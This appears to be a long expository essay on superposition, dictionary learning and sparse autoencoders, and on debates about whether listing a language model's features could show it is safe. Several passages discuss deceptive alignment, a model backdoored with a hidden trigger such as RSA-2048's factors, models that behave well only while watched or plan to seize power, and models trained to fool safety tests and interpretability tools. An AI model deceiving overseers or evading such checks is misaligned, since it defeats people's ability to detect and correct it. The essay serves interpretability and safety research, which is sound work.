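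One half of the equivalence is simple, because anyone with the unfolded activations can read off the features one by one. The other half relies on compressed sensing. Suppose researchers know every feature's direction Wᵢ and want to find the feature values xᵢ for some input from its activation vector h = Σᵢ xᵢWᵢ. Infinitely many sets of values fit, since there are more features than dimensions. But if only a few features are active at a time, the right answer should be the one with the fewest nonzero values.

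In the toy model's triangle, for example, the three directions W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2) and W₃ = (−½, −√3/2) add up to zero. An activation of h = (0.6, 0) could therefore come from feature values of (0.6, 0, 0), (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), (1.6, 1, 1) or any other values of the form (0.6 + t, t, t). Only t = 0 leaves a single feature active.

Elhage and colleagues said that unfolding works "with high probability", but it can fail. For example, when all three features in the triangle are equally active, they cancel out and unfolding detects none of them. Unfolding is least reliable on inputs that activate unusually many features at once, and the safety claim has to cover those inputs too.

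They also explained why simpler methods would fail. Without superposition, researchers could find one feature, remove its direction from the data and look for the next, much as the Gram–Schmidt process in linear algebra builds a set of perpendicular directions. In the triangle, removing W₁ leaves one dimension, in which the other two features point in opposite directions, so removing either removes both. A cruder method is to compare a model's activations with those it produced on known examples of manipulation, and to treat a small angle between them as a warning. But because unrelated features overlap, the angle can be small when there is no manipulation.

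Understanding the model on one kind of text would not be enough either. In the toy models, features that occur together tend to lie at right angles, so superposition may cause little trouble on a narrow range of inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought that understanding a model only on such a range was unlikely to support claims about safety, which must hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it.

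### Three ways out

Elhage and colleagues saw three possible solutions: training models that have no superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combining the two. They thought any of these would work if the model didn't need to match its competitors, but all three looked very difficult for large language models.

Training a toy model without superposition is easy. Adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations, λ‖h‖₁, to the loss makes the network drop features below a certain importance. The team also trained toy networks on inputs altered to make the networks fail. This reduced superposition, but removing it completely required alterations about 80% as large as the input.

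Removing superposition makes a model perform worse for its size. A model without superposition would probably need kn neurons to match one that has n neurons and uses superposition, and k could be large for language models because so many of their features are rare. As an example of a rare feature, "Toy Models of Superposition" notes that language models knew of several of its authors, although their names presumably made up far less than one in a million tokens.

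They thought there might be a way round this, because developers are limited by the amount of computation rather than the number of neurons. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only some of the blocks on each token. If it runs one block in k, it can have k times as many neurons for about the same computation. In the ideal case, inactive neurons would need no computation. If two features were each active on 1% of inputs, a neuron they shared would run on about 2% of inputs, while two separate neurons would run on 1% each. Sharing would therefore save almost no computation and would still cause interference. The team's preliminary calculations suggested that superposition would not be the best arrangement in this case. However, real mixture-of-experts models have to switch neurons on and off in whole blocks, and the team did not know how close to the ideal such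 models could come.

The phase changes in the toy models gave the advocates another reason for hope. If superposition appears abruptly, a model may have none at all under some conditions. Even a weak model without superposition would be useful, because researchers would know its features and could test their methods on it.

The alternative is to leave the model alone and look for its features afterwards, by dictionary learning. Researchers record the activations of m neurons on d inputs in a grid H, with d rows and m columns, and look for two other grids, A and B, whose product comes close to it:

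H ≈ AB.

Each of the n rows of B is the direction of one feature. A has d rows and n columns, is mostly zeros, and records how active each feature is on each input. This method doesn't reduce the model's performance, but it creates several new problems for researchers. They do not know n in advance. For a large model, H might have millions of columns and billions of rows, and there might be a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. The features they find are only "virtual neurons", so they still have to work out how the model's actual weights connect them. When developers train a model to have no superposition, interference pushes it in that direction, but researchers who decode a finished model have to deal with however much superposition it contains.

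A mixed approach would first reduce superposition a little and then decode what remained. Elhage and colleagues argued that a small reduction should barely raise the loss. If training has settled on the amount of superposition s at which the loss L is lowest, the slope of the loss there is zero, and reducing s by a small amount δ raises the loss by only about ½L″(s)δ². Halving the reduction cuts this increase to a quarter. The argument is sound, but it does not show that a reduction this small would make decoding much easier.

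By May 2023 Anthropic's team had chosen dictionary learning. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported that a few months of informal experiments had persuaded the team that superposition would not be easy to solve. The team planned a large, systematic study that would either find superposition in real models or provide strong evidence against the method. Some early decompositions suggested simple interpretations, but the team could not tell whether they had found the model's real units or "a convenient lens which might reveal some features while obscuring others".

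They also proposed finding n by defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, while a sparser A takes less, so the best n should balance the two. This method found the correct number of features in artificial data compressed into 32 dimensions. The team wrote that the same pattern in a real model would be significant evidence that there are "real features" to find.

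### What was to follow

Olah published "Interpretability Dreams" on 24 May 2023, together with that update. The essay describes what researchers might do once they had solved superposition. Olah said nearly all of its ideas had appeared in earlier papers, where readers had tended to miss them, and much of the essay consists of quotations.

The essay compares the study of features and circuits to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms, but they can go back to them to check a claim. Olah thought interpretability needed something similar because it is easy to find misleading evidence for a plausible idea about a network. For example, one layer of an image classifier may have features for snouts, fur and eyes, while the feature for dog heads appears only in the next layer. A linear probe trained to detect dog heads will still succeed on the earlier layer by combining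 the snout, fur and eye features.

It was harder to say how anyone would use a list of many millions of features. Olah answered that the list would be organised, like a large database. Features often form families, such as curve detectors for different angles, and the weights between the members of two families also follow a pattern. Anthropic had found signs of this in language models, where some neurons responded to a particular token in a particular language. A family covering 1,000 tokens in ten languages would contain 10,000 features, but a person could understand it as a single table.

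The weights might reveal larger groupings. In image classifiers built with separate branches, similar neurons tend to collect in the same branch. A small experiment found the same groups in the weights of networks without branches. Olah also expected some features to recur across models, so that studying one would make the next easier to understand.

Another option was to have AI systems do the analysis. OpenAI researchers had just used one language model to write explanations of the neurons in another. Olah thought this might be necessary but would still require solving superposition. He preferred to leave the analysis to people if possible, because an AI's audit is only as trustworthy as the AI itself. He also admitted that he disliked the idea, much as some mathematicians dislike the computer proof of the four-colour theorem because no person can follow it.

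Most of the evidence for this larger structure came from image classifiers. Olah blamed superposition for making the structure hard to find in language models. In the talk, he guessed that superposition works best when it overlays two unrelated computations, which would hide any division into parts. He gave the same explanation for why the groups fade in the later layers of image classifiers. He may be right, but a language model that lacked such structure would look the same, and nobody could tell the difference without first undoing the superposition. So Olah's answer to the problem of scale depended heavily on solving superposition.

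The essay describes everything in it as "extremely speculative and uncertain". The team's "north star" was to prove safety from a complete list of features, but Olah said this had "a significant chance of not working".

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Olah and Adam Jermyn listed the mechanisms they thought would matter most for safety, including those for deliberate lying, planning, influencing a user's emotions, and recognising that the model is a model and could be switched off. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites Olah and Jermyn alongside the toy-models paper as a source for enumerative safety. But looking for particular mechanisms is a more modest project than ruling them out, because a researcher who fails to find a mechanism for lying has learned little without a complete list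 of the model's features.

### How much others thought depended on it

In 2021 Olah called scale the main drawback of studying circuits. By the February 2023 talk, he was more optimistic about scale but "very worried about superposition", and thought the value of the research for safety would "rise or fall" on it. Language models had made the problem look worse. A single photograph contains many vertical edges, but he guessed that his own name appeared once in a hundred million tokens, or less often. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he said that in mid-2023 he would have named superposition as the most important open problem and scale as perhaps the next.

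Nanda also called superposition a "core problem" in an interview on the podcast AXRP in February 2023, but thought interpretability could be useful without a complete list of features. Nanda said it would be "reasonably useful" if a large team could spend two years looking for signs of misalignment in one system. A one-day test for deception would be better, and automated checks that other safety researchers could use would be better still. Nanda thought people would most likely need help from AI systems to reverse engineer a frontier model completely.

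Hubinger had considered claims about the whole model before the toy-models paper appeared. Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (June 2022) distinguishes best-case transparency, which means understanding some part of a model, from worst-case transparency, which means being able to say whether a given thing exists anywhere in it. Deceptive alignment calls for worst-case transparency, since a deceptive model might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot simulate.

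Hubinger, however, saw scale as the only new obstacle to understanding a model's individual parts, and called it "absolutely a tractable problem". Hubinger thought it would be much harder to build tools that still gave correct answers after developers had trained a model against them, and harder still to use those tools on a model that was trying to evade them. A complete list of features would meet Hubinger's demand for a view of the whole model, but the tools that produced it might still fail once developers trained a model against them.

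In November 2022, Conjecture summarised discussions among researchers from several organisations, with comments from Olah, Nanda and Tristan Hume, a main contributor to the toy-models paper. Conjecture found the case for superposition compelling but reported "a range of views" on how central the problem was and how easy it would be to solve. It warned that researchers blamed so much on superposition that people might think solving it would solve interpretability. Another possible barrier was that networks might distinguish features by the length of an activation vector as well as its direction. Someone who had listed only directions might then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

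### Which texts answered critics

Elhage and colleagues published the strategic argument on 14 September 2022, before its best-known critiques appeared in 2023. They were setting out a research programme, not replying to opponents, and they described the difficulties of each solution themselves. The doubts in Conjecture's overview also came from people working on the problem.

Olah began his talk by recalling a former colleague who had told him that all interpretability research was obviously "bullshit". He said he could not settle the matter in a talk and invited sceptics to discuss it with him afterwards. But he argued that people too often treat interpretability as either trivial or impossible, when it might just be very hard, like reverse engineering the Linux kernel.

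The writings of May 2023 answer the objection that mechanistic interpretability cannot scale to large models. Anthropic's update called this criticism common and "very reasonable", and "Interpretability Dreams" is largely a reply to it, although the essay names no critics. Neither the talk nor the essay addresses Shah's 2022 objection that an audit might change little even if it worked, and neither considers at length whether something besides superposition had made language models hard to interpret.

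Anthropic published the first major results of its dictionary-learning study on 4 October 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues. Critics who wrote earlier that year were judging a plan that Anthropic had not yet shown to work on any language model.

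## The critics' case that superposition was neither new nor the main problem

In February 2023, Olah said the value of interpretability for safety would depend on superposition. That same month, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a series of twelve blog posts that disagreed. Casper worked on interpretability himself and wanted tools that engineers could use to find and fix faults. He argued that AI safety researchers had renamed a problem that others had studied for a decade, and that superposition was not the hardest part of explaining a network.

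In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses on AI safety, went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He called the plan to list every feature "doomed from the start" and doubted that dictionary learning would rescue it. He told readers that he had preferred to make his claims too strong and let people disagree, and readers did disagree with him.

### Superposition and entanglement

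Casper traced the problem to Bengio and colleagues, who in 2012 described the "entanglement" of representations among a network's neurons. A large literature on disentanglement followed. Other researchers had used other names for it. Thorpe discussed in 1989 how a code could represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In 2016 Arora and colleagues called words with several meanings "polysemous" and described the vectors representing them as being in "superposition", four years before Olah and colleagues used the term for image classifiers.

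One of Casper's headings equated polysemanticity and superposition with entanglement. He acknowledged that the toy-models paper discussed earlier work much more thoroughly than *Zoom In* had, but complained that two groups were working on the same problem under different names. He had often heard people in AI safety advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading widely, which meant many of them would learn only one of the two literatures.

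Elhage and colleagues wrote in their introduction that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and pointed to compressed sensing and to theories of how brains encode information. They did claim that their demonstration of it was new. They also distinguished their problem from disentanglement. Researchers on disentanglement usually train a model to generate images from a short list of internal numbers, and try to make each number control one major factor, such as lighting or the angle of an object. This assumes that a few factors explain most of the data. Elhage and colleagues asked what would happen if a very large number of rare features, each unimportant by itself, mattered a great deal together. The model would then have too few numbers to give each feature its own, and superposition might be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult.

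They added that a common design choice could make superposition worse. Many of these image generators are built on the assumption that their internal numbers follow a normal distribution. A rare feature does not, because it is zero on most inputs, but the sum of many rare features looks closer to normal.

A two-neuron example shows why superposition should not be equated with entanglement. Suppose a network stores two features along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The features are also entangled in Casper's sense, because neurons and concepts do not match one to one. But the directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. If the network stored three features in the same two dimensions, as in superposition, no choice of axes could give each feature its own.

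Under Elhage and colleagues' formal test, features are in superposition when the matrix WᵀW is not invertible, where the columns of W are the feature directions. For two perpendicular features, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is invertible. For three features in two dimensions, it is never invertible. In an interview with Filan in May 2023, Casper described superposition more loosely, as storing concepts along directions that are not all perpendicular. His description would include two directions 60 degrees apart in a plane, which the formal test excludes because a point's two coordinates are enough to solve for the two feature values.

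*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same distinction with an example from language models. GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons, or fewer than 2%. This shows that most of the neurons are hard to summarise, but not why they are.

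The older term "distributed representation" was ambiguous in a similar way. In May 2023, Olah's *Distributed Representations* separated two ideas within it, composition and superposition. The toy-models paper illustrates both with an example borrowed from neuroscience, in which a network must recognise sixteen objects, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. The network could use eight neurons, one for each shape and each colour, and represent every object as a combination. Or it could number the objects from 0 to 15 and represent each number in binary with four neurons. The first code separates meaningful parts, while the second uses fewer neurons but works only if the network never has to represent two objects at once.

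Casper was therefore right that the problems are related and that the vocabulary was not new. But the advocates believed that language models have more features than axes, and methods that give each feature its own axis cannot work in that case. This limits how much AI safety researchers could have borrowed from earlier work.

Filan pressed Casper on what they had missed. Casper's main example was a 2022 Anthropic study that made neurons compete, an idea with precedents in the disentanglement literature. Filan noted that the study had used the established name for the idea. Casper replied that its authors probably knew the earlier work, and that he was concerned with what the wider community noticed and discussed. He also allowed that separate vocabularies can enrich a subject, as happened when mathematicians defined computation with both Turing machines and the lambda calculus. When Filan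 asked for neglected work from outside the community, Casper said he had no very good answer and mentioned research on adversarial examples.

Readers of the original post had raised similar objections. One doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's paper and run very similar experiments. Casper answered that the isolation was needless and had caused redundant work, but he did not name such a paper. Another reader argued that restating an old idea can be productive, because nobody sees all the consequences of what they already know. The charge of insularity may still have been fair, but Casper had not shown that another field had already published a solution to superposition.

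Casper, one of the critics, and Martin Wattenberg, one of the main contributors to the toy-models paper, later helped write the same review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

### The difficulty of finding an explanation

Casper's second argument did not depend on whether superposition was new. He divided mechanistic interpretability into two steps: forming a hypothesis about the algorithm a network is running, and testing how well it fits. Casper thought the second step was manageable. Redwood Research had recently developed causal scrubbing, which replaces internal activations that should not matter under the hypothesis and checks whether the network still behaves as before. Researchers can use such tests to evaluate a hypothesis, but they still need another way to come up with a good one.

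He compared the first step to three established problems in computer science. Working out an algorithm from a description of the task is program synthesis, and working it out from examples of inputs and outputs is program induction. Working it out from the network's weights resembles translating a program from one language to another. Researchers had struggled with all three for decades. Even translation between Python and Java still relied on many hand-written rules, though both languages consist of discrete symbols that people can read, whereas weights are neither discrete nor readable.

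Casper thought interpretability researchers had avoided this difficulty by choosing easy tasks. They had explained how small networks add numbers or continue a repeated sequence, tasks for which a person can guess the algorithm. But if a person can easily write a program for a task, nobody needs a neural network to do it. He concluded that success on these tasks was weak evidence that people could explain the faults of an advanced system, and that researchers should concentrate on automating the search for hypotheses.

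Casper also warned that a neat explanation might describe something the network does not do. In 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues removed connections from networks with random weights until what remained performed a task well, without training any of the weights. Casper argued that a subnetwork may perform a task in isolation without performing it inside the full network.

One reader called it "possible but far from obvious" that mechanistic interpretability requires program synthesis, and said that toy problems had often led scientists to theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed about science in general, but he thought these toy problems were qualitatively easier than the real ones, and he saw no clear trend towards competitive tools after six years of work on circuits. Another reader objected to the demand for full automation, arguing that people could still contribute as long as the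 human effort grew much more slowly than the network.

Filan noted that interpretability researchers have information about the task, the network's behaviour and its weights all at once. They might also settle for less than a complete translation. A type checker finds certain errors in a program without any information about the program's purpose, and a similar tool might flag suspicious parts of a network. Casper liked the idea, though he knew of few examples.

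However, Filan mentioned a worst-case result that someone can hide a harmful response in a two-layer network so well that finding it is as hard as a difficult graph problem, even when every weight is visible. Filan therefore thought that researchers should try to build networks whose structure makes them easier to read, and that they might learn from toy problems which structures help. Casper also favoured building more interpretable networks, and was surprised that safety researchers spent so little effort on it.

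The advocates had some evidence that hypotheses come more easily once the features are clear. Olah's team could read the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 because each neuron in it had one meaning, and they rebuilt the curve detectors by hand. Casper could reply that detecting a curve is a simple task. Neither side had a case in which superposition was resolved and the features were known, but the algorithm was complicated. The comparison with program translation is also dated, because language models have become far better at writing and translating code. They may help with hypotheses, as Casper expected. But people write Java programs, while a trained network may contain no algorithm that a person would recognise.

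Casper had evidence that even the features might be unrecognisable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper, used images altered so slightly that people barely notice, but enough to make a classifier identify them as a chosen wrong object. The researchers labelled each image with that wrong object and trained a new network on these images. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people, yet the network learned to classify unaltered images with some success. The faint patterns added to the images must therefore carry real information about what is in a picture, and networks use it.

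If language models rely on anything similar, undoing superposition could produce a list of features that nobody can describe. Filan suggested that such features might resemble a pattern in mathematics that looks random until someone finds the theorem behind it. Casper thought this possible, but expected it to require new basic concepts and a great deal of automation.

The same fragility made Casper doubt that interpretability could show that a model would never do something. Tiny changes to an input regularly make networks behave in unexpected ways, and engineers did not commonly use the existing methods for proving guarantees about networks. Elhage and colleagues had found a link between superposition and this vulnerability, which offered some hope that removing superposition would reduce the vulnerability, but they had seen the link only in toy models.

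Casper nevertheless shared their main reason for looking inside models. He told Filan about an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is extremely hard to factor. No tester could produce that input, but someone who examined the network might still find the part that checks for it. Casper knew of only one other promising approach, which was to disturb a model's internal activations during training and teach it to behave well anyway. He thought that safety research needed mechanistic interpretability, but that existing methods were far from what engineers would need.

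### From features to dangerous behaviour

Segerie mainly objected to judging a model's safety from a list of its features. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns might be dangerous, or it might simply recognise guns. He compared features to atoms, which reveal little about whether the thing they make up is dangerous.

Elhage and colleagues had anticipated this objection in their footnote about circuits, which concerns what deception features connect to rather than whether they exist. Connections can distinguish the two cases in the gun example, because a feature that helps a model describe a photograph has a different role from one that helps it plan an attack. The objection shows that searching for features with alarming names would not work, but the advocates did not plan to do that.

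Segerie knew about the version with circuits, which Olah had restated in *Interpretability Dreams*, but dismissed it too quickly as the same idea in different terms. Moving to circuits does, however, give researchers much more to check. Circuits are combinations of features, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs and 167 quadrillion triples. Researchers would not have to examine them all, because most features presumably have no strong connection to one another, but they would still need a reason to think that the weak connections did not matter collectively.

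Segerie also argued that the properties people fear belong to whole systems. His examples included hacking, flattery and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. Each is useful, so removing them would make the model worse at its job. A model could also deceive people through the way its parts interact with each other and the outside world, even if no single part was dangerous. The advocates could answer that a circuit for deception would be one such combination of parts. But they would need to know which combination to look for, and Olah had admitted that it was unclear how to define deliberate deception.

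Some dangerous behaviour may not yet exist in a model, even as a combination of parts. Segerie quoted Hubinger's comparison of a deceptive model to a cleaning robot in a factory, which has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan to do so. It might behave well because that is a good general strategy when someone is watching. An inspector could then understand every circuit and find no plan to seize power. The inspector would have to predict what the model would work out in new circumstances, which is harder than reading what it represents now.

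Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, made a related argument in a talk at MIT in March 2023. Leahy expected advanced AI systems to learn as they go and to do much of their thinking outside the network, for example in notes or through other tools, so understanding them would also require a model of their surroundings. Segerie borrowed Leahy's example of an AI that follows a recipe from a book. A complete list of the model's features might show that it can read and follow recipes, but not what is in the book. Any method that examines only the network has this limit, however well it handles superposition. Leahy called the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early, and feared that companies would use its findings to build stronger systems rather than to control them.

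Relations between features pose a further problem within the network. To describe a red triangle next to a blue square, a model must represent four features and which colour goes with which shape. Elhage and colleagues noted this "binding problem" in a footnote and set it aside. *Relational Composition* (2024) argues that a search for meaningful directions might miss such information. It discusses evidence that language models use "ID" vectors, which work like labels linking one thing to another. Such a vector may have no meaning of its own that a researcher could write down. This supports Segerie's suspicion of lists and offers a more specific mechanism than he did.

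### The missing definition of a feature

Segerie argued that nobody could check features one by one and obtain a guarantee without being able to say what a feature was. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". It could be any property that people understand, but this would exclude properties that a scientific model represents before its users understand them. Elhage and colleagues therefore preferred the third definition, that a feature is a property that would get its own neuron in a large enough network.

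Elhage and colleagues thought researchers should not settle on a definition too early, and cited the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how often mathematicians have had to revise theirs. That is reasonable for research, since people studied heat long before they could define it. But anyone who claims that a list of features is complete needs to say what counts as a feature. In another footnote, they conceded that their definition is unhelpful for features that researchers have observed only in superposition, which they called the much more common case. To confirm that such a feature was real, someone would have to train larger and larger networks until one had a neuron for it.

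This is Segerie's best argument against using the list of features as a guarantee, and the advocates had only a preliminary answer. In May 2023 Anthropic proposed defining features through the simplest factorisation of a model's activations, which it had tried on artificial data. Segerie welcomed the team's work on the concept but said that neither the May update nor the July one answered his objections to listing features.

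He was less convincing about the amount of computation required. He wrote that superposition would force researchers to go through every set of neurons, or even every direction, and that this would be impossible. Dictionary learning is meant to avoid this search.

In a later review of the post, Segerie said he had been surprised by how well dictionary learning worked and might have been wrong about whether researchers could list features. He still did not see how to turn the list into a safety argument. Suppose a developer trains a model to misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger, and researchers then apply dictionary learning to the model's activations on ordinary text. Segerie argued that if the trigger never appears in that text, the method will not find a feature for the hidden behaviour. The list was supposed to cover what testing misses, but dictionary learning finds features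 from a sample of inputs, so the list may omit behaviours that do not occur in the sample.

### Whether the research needed a plan

Segerie thought there were more direct ways to get the benefits usually claimed for interpretability. To find deception, he preferred to test a model's behaviour and monitor the reasoning it writes out in English. He also worried about how many people were working on interpretability. At the end of one AI safety training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 projects were on the subject.

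Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability but rejected the rest of the argument. Ngo argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Interpretability offered the best chance of a principled understanding of deep learning, Ngo thought, and that was reason enough to pursue it. Safety researchers too often reasoned backwards from the outcome they wanted instead of forwards from what they could learn next, according to Ngo.

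In the discussion below *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie replied that Ngo's argument "proves too much", because an appeal to unforeseen benefits could justify almost any research, and that people had to examine each programme's particular difficulties. The reply is fair, but Ngo's argument does not depend on listing every feature, since basic science could succeed even if that plan failed. That success would not support the claim that had made superposition seem so urgent, which was that researchers could rule out dangerous behaviour.

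Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, gave a more concrete defence. Shah saw interpretability mainly as a way to give other safety methods new capabilities. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a judge, and interpretability might let each one criticise what the other was internally "thinking about" as well as what it said. It might also help testers find the consideration a model's answer depends on and construct a situation where the model gets that consideration wrong. After an accident, it might help investigators tell deception from an ordinary mistake.

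None of these uses requires a complete list of features. Shah was becoming less enthusiastic about working out circuits by hand and more interested in practical tasks, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at such tasks. Shah acknowledged that colleagues disagreed, partly because they thought researchers would make more progress on basic problems such as superposition by working on them directly.

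Shah also pointed out that some of Segerie's objections applied beyond interpretability. For example, if developers train a model to satisfy any safety test, the model may learn to fool the test. He suggested that an honest title would have been "against almost every theory of impact of alignment". Segerie largely agreed. He thought governance was more neglected, and that enough cooperation between developers would prevent disaster, whereas no amount of interpretability would.

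*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, grants that Segerie had three valid general reasons for doubt, but argues that such a broad critique must show that, in the vast majority of plausible futures, interpretability would not noticeably improve safety. Segerie did not show this, and Shah's examples make it harder to show.

### Greenblatt's standard for success

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought mechanistic interpretability would "probably" have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful, and he described what that would require in a comment on Segerie's post. Researchers would first divide a model, or some behaviour of the model, into parts of any kind, such as features or neurons. Then they would choose parts at random and, for almost every one, they would have to explain 90% of the optimisation that training had applied to it. The unexplained 10% should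 not be predictably more important than the rest. Finally, they would have to combine the explanations into an understanding of the whole and use it to answer questions, such as whether the model was deceptive.

The random choice matters because researchers usually publish the parts they understand best. Casper had complained about this too, comparing the striking images in one well-known paper on image classifiers with typical images from the same technique, which were much harder to describe.

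Greenblatt measured optimisation by training. Roughly, if people built an AI system from an explanation that met the standard, it should work as well as the original would have worked with 90% of the computation used to train it. This is much stricter than it sounds, because extra training brings diminishing returns. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss L depends on its training computation C as

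L ∝ C^(−0.05).

A model trained with 90% of the computation would have a loss only 0.5% higher, since 0.9^(−0.05) ≈ 1.005, and one trained with 10% would have a loss 12% higher. An explanation that raised the loss by 12% might therefore look quite good but account for only a tenth of the training computation. Greenblatt estimated that the standard would require researchers to explain well over 99% of the loss.

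The explanations would also be very long. Human concepts might make them up to 1,000 times shorter than the model, measured in bits, but probably not more. Greenblatt calculated that explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. The calculation allows ten bits for each word and seems to count each parameter as about one bit, so it is rough. Nobody would read the explanation from beginning to end, so people would need some way to search it, as they would with the organised database of features that Olah imagined.

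Published work fell far short of this standard, even in two cases where the researchers had chosen what to explain. Greenblatt estimated that the research on curve detectors, among the most thorough in the field, explained about 50% of the loss and probably well under 10% of the optimisation. Segerie cited the other case, in which Redwood's researchers used causal scrubbing to test an account of induction heads in a two-layer model. After four rounds of refinement, their account recovered 86% of the loss.

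Greenblatt's standard does not mention superposition, but it separates finding good parts from explaining them, two tasks that people had combined under the phrase "solving superposition". Even if dictionary learning supplied good parts, researchers would still have to explain them, including the dull and confusing ones, and Casper's doubts about hypotheses apply to that work. In one respect Greenblatt asked for less than advocates such as Elhage and colleagues, who wanted a complete list. An explanation of 90% could leave out the one rare mechanism that makes a model dangerous.

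Greenblatt saw no easier way for mechanistic interpretability to answer questions about deception and still compete with simpler top-down methods. Most researchers in the field did not seem to be on a direct path to success on this scale. Greenblatt was "somewhat on board" with the Anthropic team's work, and thought that even a laborious method would be a large step forward if it gave reasonable results on randomly chosen parts.

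## Dictionary learning and the claim that the rest was engineering

While Casper and Segerie were making their objections, several researchers were trying to recover features from the activations of real language models. Two teams published results in September and October 2023, within weeks of Segerie's post. Both used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that does dictionary learning by reconstructing activations from a wide layer in which most values are zero. One team was at Anthropic, which announced that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

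### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record a layer's activation vector h, which has m numbers, for each token. The autoencoder's encoder turns h into a longer list f of n numbers, one for each feature in the dictionary. Its decoder then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Df + b

E and D are grids of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ measures how active feature i is on the current input. Training adjusts all four to reduce the average of

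L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first part is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, with a weight λ that the researchers choose. They also keep every column of D at length 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to match.

Without the penalty, an autoencoder this wide could copy its input perfectly and find nothing of interest. Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions as the triangle described earlier, along (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and only one of them is active at a time. One possible dictionary consists of these three directions. Another has four, pointing right, left, up and down. Both can rebuild every input exactly, but they need different amounts of activity to do it:

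| Active feature, with value 1 | h | Total activity, three true directions | Total activity, four axis directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 1.37 |
| Third | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 1.37 |

Both dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the true directions. In general, when a vector is a sum of directions of length 1 with positive weights, the weights add up to at least the vector's length, and they equal it only if every direction used points the same way as the vector. So if features occur one at a time, the dictionary that reconstructs them with the lowest penalty has one direction for each feature.

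Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions as the columns of D, uses the same directions as the rows of E, and has b and c set to zero. When the first feature is 0.6 and the other two are 0, the activation vector is (0.6, 0). The encoder's three sums are 0.6, −0.3 and −0.3, and the ReLU turns these into 0.6, 0 and 0, so the autoencoder recovers all three feature values from two numbers.

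The penalty makes these values less accurate. For a single active feature with value v and estimate f, the loss is (v − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = v − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when a value of 0.6 is estimated as 0.5, and any value below 0.1 is estimated as zero. A smaller λ would reduce these errors, but it would also weaken the pressure to find the right directions.

The encoder makes further mistakes when features are active together. If the first feature is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, then h is about (0.4, 0.35), and even without a penalty the encoder gives 0.4 and 0.1. A slower algorithm could find the right answer by searching for the smallest total activity that rebuilds h exactly. The autoencoder has only one step, and no choice of E and c gives the right values for every pair.

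### The first attempts

In December 2022, three months after the toy-models paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described this method in Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested it on artificial data, made by adding up about five at a time of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. The autoencoder found these directions as long as the penalty was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding the directions. Dictionaries up to eight times too large also recovered nearly all of the directions.

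With a real model, nobody knows the true directions. A low reconstruction error does not show that an autoencoder has learned them, because the error is also low when the penalty is too small and the directions are wrong. The team therefore looked for indirect signs, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, which should both contain the directions if they really exist. On the artificial data, this agreement was highest at the right size. On a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features.

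Conjecture's team also reported "very weak, tentative evidence" of more than 100,000 features in this model, whose residual stream had only 256 dimensions. If larger models had a similar ratio, decoding one might cost more than training it. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many people had read too much into it. He suspected that the autoencoders had been trained too briefly, and came to think the team had been wrong to divide the penalty by the size of the dictionary. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* confirmed the result on artificial data in June 2023 and noted that the original method had struggled on real models.

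Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile tried to train language models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues later explained that they had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

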